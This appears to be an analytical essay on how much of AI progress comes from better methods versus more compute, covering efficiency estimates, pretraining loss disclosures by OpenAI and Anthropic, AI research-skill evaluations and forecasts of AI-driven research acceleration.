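The example uses historical rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) estimated that methods became 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023, or about eight times in two years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and others, 2025) cites this alongside an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 17-fold in two years.

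The newest models are usually also the largest, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and ideas. Gundlach and colleagues mention Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could cut the 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency over the whole period by a factor of about ten. The efficiency of methods would then have only about doubled each year.

Tests also stop being useful for comparing models once every new model scores close to 100%, so no single test covers a decade of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and tests on one scale. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and its score approaches 100% as tests get easier and 0% as they get harder. They fitted this rule to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65,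 and the ability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 a year.

From this scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about six times as efficient each year. They scored finished models, so their figure includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, whereas the 2024 study concentrated on pretraining. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, a sixfold gain would raise the share due to methods from 42% to 56%. The estimate assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

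The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. It fits a line through the models that reached each level with less compute than any earlier model. For 2023 to 2025, the estimated fall is 16- to 60-fold a year.

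One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks very efficient by comparison. The reply was that the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at levels of ability where neither model appeared. The critic found those numbers reasonable, or slightly high, as estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given test score falls, but still thought they overstated algorithmic progress. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a latecomer knows the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's answers. The higher figures are useful for predicting how soon other developers will match today's best models, but are little help in predicting how fast the best models will improve.

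### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

That last point affects the outside estimates. If analysts credited a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it had used 10²⁶, they underestimated its efficiency fivefold. If that error grew from zero over three years, a measured gain of sixfold a year would actually have been about tenfold. But if they had overestimated the compute of older models by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right. Outsiders can't tell which happened from a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, because they would need a figure for each model.

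Kaplan's claim is about the compute in a single training run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since a company also needs it for experiments and for generating training data. Finding a method that saves compute in the final run may take many experimental runs. Someone who believes in scaling can therefore accept everything Kaplan wrote and add that Anthropic found its ideas by using compute to search for them.

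Anthropic also has a policy interest here. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, notes that several American laws set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Anthropic has argued since June for 10²⁵. This interest helps explain why the company made the disclosure, but it is no reason to doubt what was disclosed.

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI, which had published its own pretraining losses on 22 November. It measured them on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48%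 for the unreleased model.

Most of that change is very recent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and improvement in finished models' measured abilities did not speed up nearly as much.

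Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The loss curve is open to some doubt because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens along the way and used little test data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

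Kaplan's comparison of loss with ability supports Mowshowitz's reading. The last column below is Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
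| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one. The index also favours Claude a little, because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. Comparing models from the same company is safer. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

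A forecaster who watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Developers added a stage of training and then used a lot of compute on it, so neither "more of the same recipe" nor steady refinement describes the change very well.

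### Improvements that need scale

A single yearly rate of efficiency improvement, such as threefold or sixfold, implies that developers gain equally at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. They define the gain from a new method as f(C), the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old method trained with compute C. The usual estimates assume that f(C) is constant.

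Better normalization and better optimizers (the rules for adjusting weights) each brought less than a twofold gain, other changes brought less, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the small-scale gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold, even with generous allowances for data and other things they didn't test.

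Two changes account for most of the difference, because their value grows with compute. Extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. Chinchilla's better balance between weights and text gave a 3.7-fold gain at the same scale, and all other changes together gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two large changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale.

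The worked example could split a gain between compute and ideas only because it assumed that better methods would give an 8-fold gain at any scale. If a method gives a small developer an 8-fold gain and a large one a 350-fold gain, the larger gain comes from the idea and the compute together. A developer who had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen methods improve only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have brought.

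The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used as the starting point. Many modern transformers use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network and makes training about twice as efficient. Suppose a developer builds a larger model of this kind every year without changing the method. Compared with LSTMs, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, each year's model is about twice as efficient, so there appears to be no progress from one year to the next.

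These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a millionth of the 2023 figure. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figure of 352, since the advantage already grew within the range the researchers tested.

### Whether any of the improvements was an insight

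Byrnes drew on this work for his own breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which has one huge step (the transformer), one corrected mistake (Chinchilla) and a separate place for reasoning. He thinks developers otherwise kept their settings close to the best known values, so there was little to gain from tuning. The estimates that Gundlach and colleagues made or collected give a rough size for each type:

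| Change | Gain in efficiency | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold at 2023 scale | New architecture |
| Chinchilla's balance | 3.7-fold at 2023 scale | Corrected setting |
| Normalization, optimizers and similar | Each under 2-fold | Refinement |
| Mixture of experts | About 2-fold | Refinement |
| Better tokenizers | About 1.7-fold, very uncertain | Refinement |
| Better choice of data | Up to 3-fold, very uncertain | Refinement |
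| Reasoning | About 10-fold | New training stage |

The transformer has the best claim to being a scientific insight, but researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs before 2017. The new idea was that a network could do without the LSTM. Reasoning models also combined known parts, reinforcement learning and written-out steps. The discovery was how well the combination worked once models could solve some hard problems by themselves. Neither change supplied the general principle of learning that Sutskever is looking for.

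Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if most of the gain came from one architecture, future progress may depend on finding another rather than on more small refinements. This favours the new-ideas side. But their evidence stops in 2023, and they ran no experiments on data. They cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is right, much of the recent gain came from neither a new architecture nor larger runs.

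Outsiders can't settle this for 2026, because neither company has explained what made its losses fall so quickly. Pachocki wrote that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The word "fundamental" suggests more than cleaner data, but he may have been describing many medium-sized improvements.

### Whether scale now buys ideas

If larger models can do research, more compute could lead to new ideas without anyone first understanding what is missing. Automated searches have already improved learning rules in narrow settings. Two sets of results from late 2026 concern the broader work of an AI researcher.

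*TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt.

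Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. If an expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach some result, the model would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably more efficient, but how much more is very uncertain. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

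The acceleration disappears when performance is measured by final scores, which gives a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. Both results can be true because progress on a hard problem usually slows towards the end, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score halfway through. Efficiency matters more if laboratories are short of chips for experiments, and final scores matter more if the laboratories need better results than anyone has obtained so far.

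METR tested a wider range of work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

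AI models did much worse on tasks where a good answer is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other studies have found a similar weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.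 TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to choose questions, because the researchers set the problems. If AI lacks an essential idea, choosing the problem may be the hardest part of finding it.

METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on research inside a company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that this evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

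Faster engineering speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast at the time of writing, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, experiments still need compute, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. METR's later figure is much higher, so either AI's contribution has grown or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

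The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that this will turn into a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

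In a simple model, each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to bring a further gain r times as large. The total gain is the original multiplied by 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is 1. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, as he estimates, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds only 11 to 25% to the original gain.

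Naam wrote in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. His view is compatible with a doubled pace, because AI could speed up research once and leave it at the new speed. But METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, which conflicts with one of his main reasons. He says he could be wrong and asks for better data. The most relevant data are probably in the passages that Anthropic redacted.

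### What each answer does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when developers will have 1,000 times today's effective compute. The date depends heavily on what the forecaster counts:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4.1-fold, methods stay fixed | 4.1-fold | 4.9 |
| Methods also improve 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 8.6-fold | 3.2 |
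| Methods also improve 2.83-fold (the 2024 study) | 11.6-fold | 2.8 |
| Methods also improve sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 24.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Compute stays fixed, methods improve sixfold | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Compute stays fixed, methods improve 2.83-fold | 2.83-fold | 6.6 |

As long as compute keeps growing, the disagreement about methods changes the date by only about a year. The last two rows are less secure because they assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate without more compute, which would not happen if most gains need scale. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale grew by only about 9% a year, and at that rate the wait would be 80 years. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, since it leaves out data and reinforcement learning, but it shows how much the wait depends on whether methods can improve without more compute.

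Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built this dependence into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in spending delays AI through both smaller training runs and fewer new methods. They assume that software improvements alone cannot drive a runaway process. A forecaster who expects AI to do most of the research would reject that assumption.

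Another approach is to extrapolate results and ignore their causes. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their scale and got a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this naive because it doesn't account for what might slow the trend. Extrapolating loss curves has the same problem. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, that would take two and a half to four months at the pace since February 2026, or 17 to 28 months at the pace of the previous four years. As Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the curve, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

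None of these methods can be used to predict when someone will have an essential idea that is still missing. Forecasters can at best assume a rate. If such ideas arrive at random about once every ten years, the chance of one within the next three years is 26%, however long the field has already waited. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would be 45%. Hassabis puts the chance that AGI needs a big idea at about half. Assuming that means a single idea, the chance that nothing essential will be missing in three years is 63% at the original rate and 73% at the doubled rate.

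These figures leave out the time between having the idea and recognising its value, which could be long if the idea, like the transformer, shows its full advantage only at large scale.
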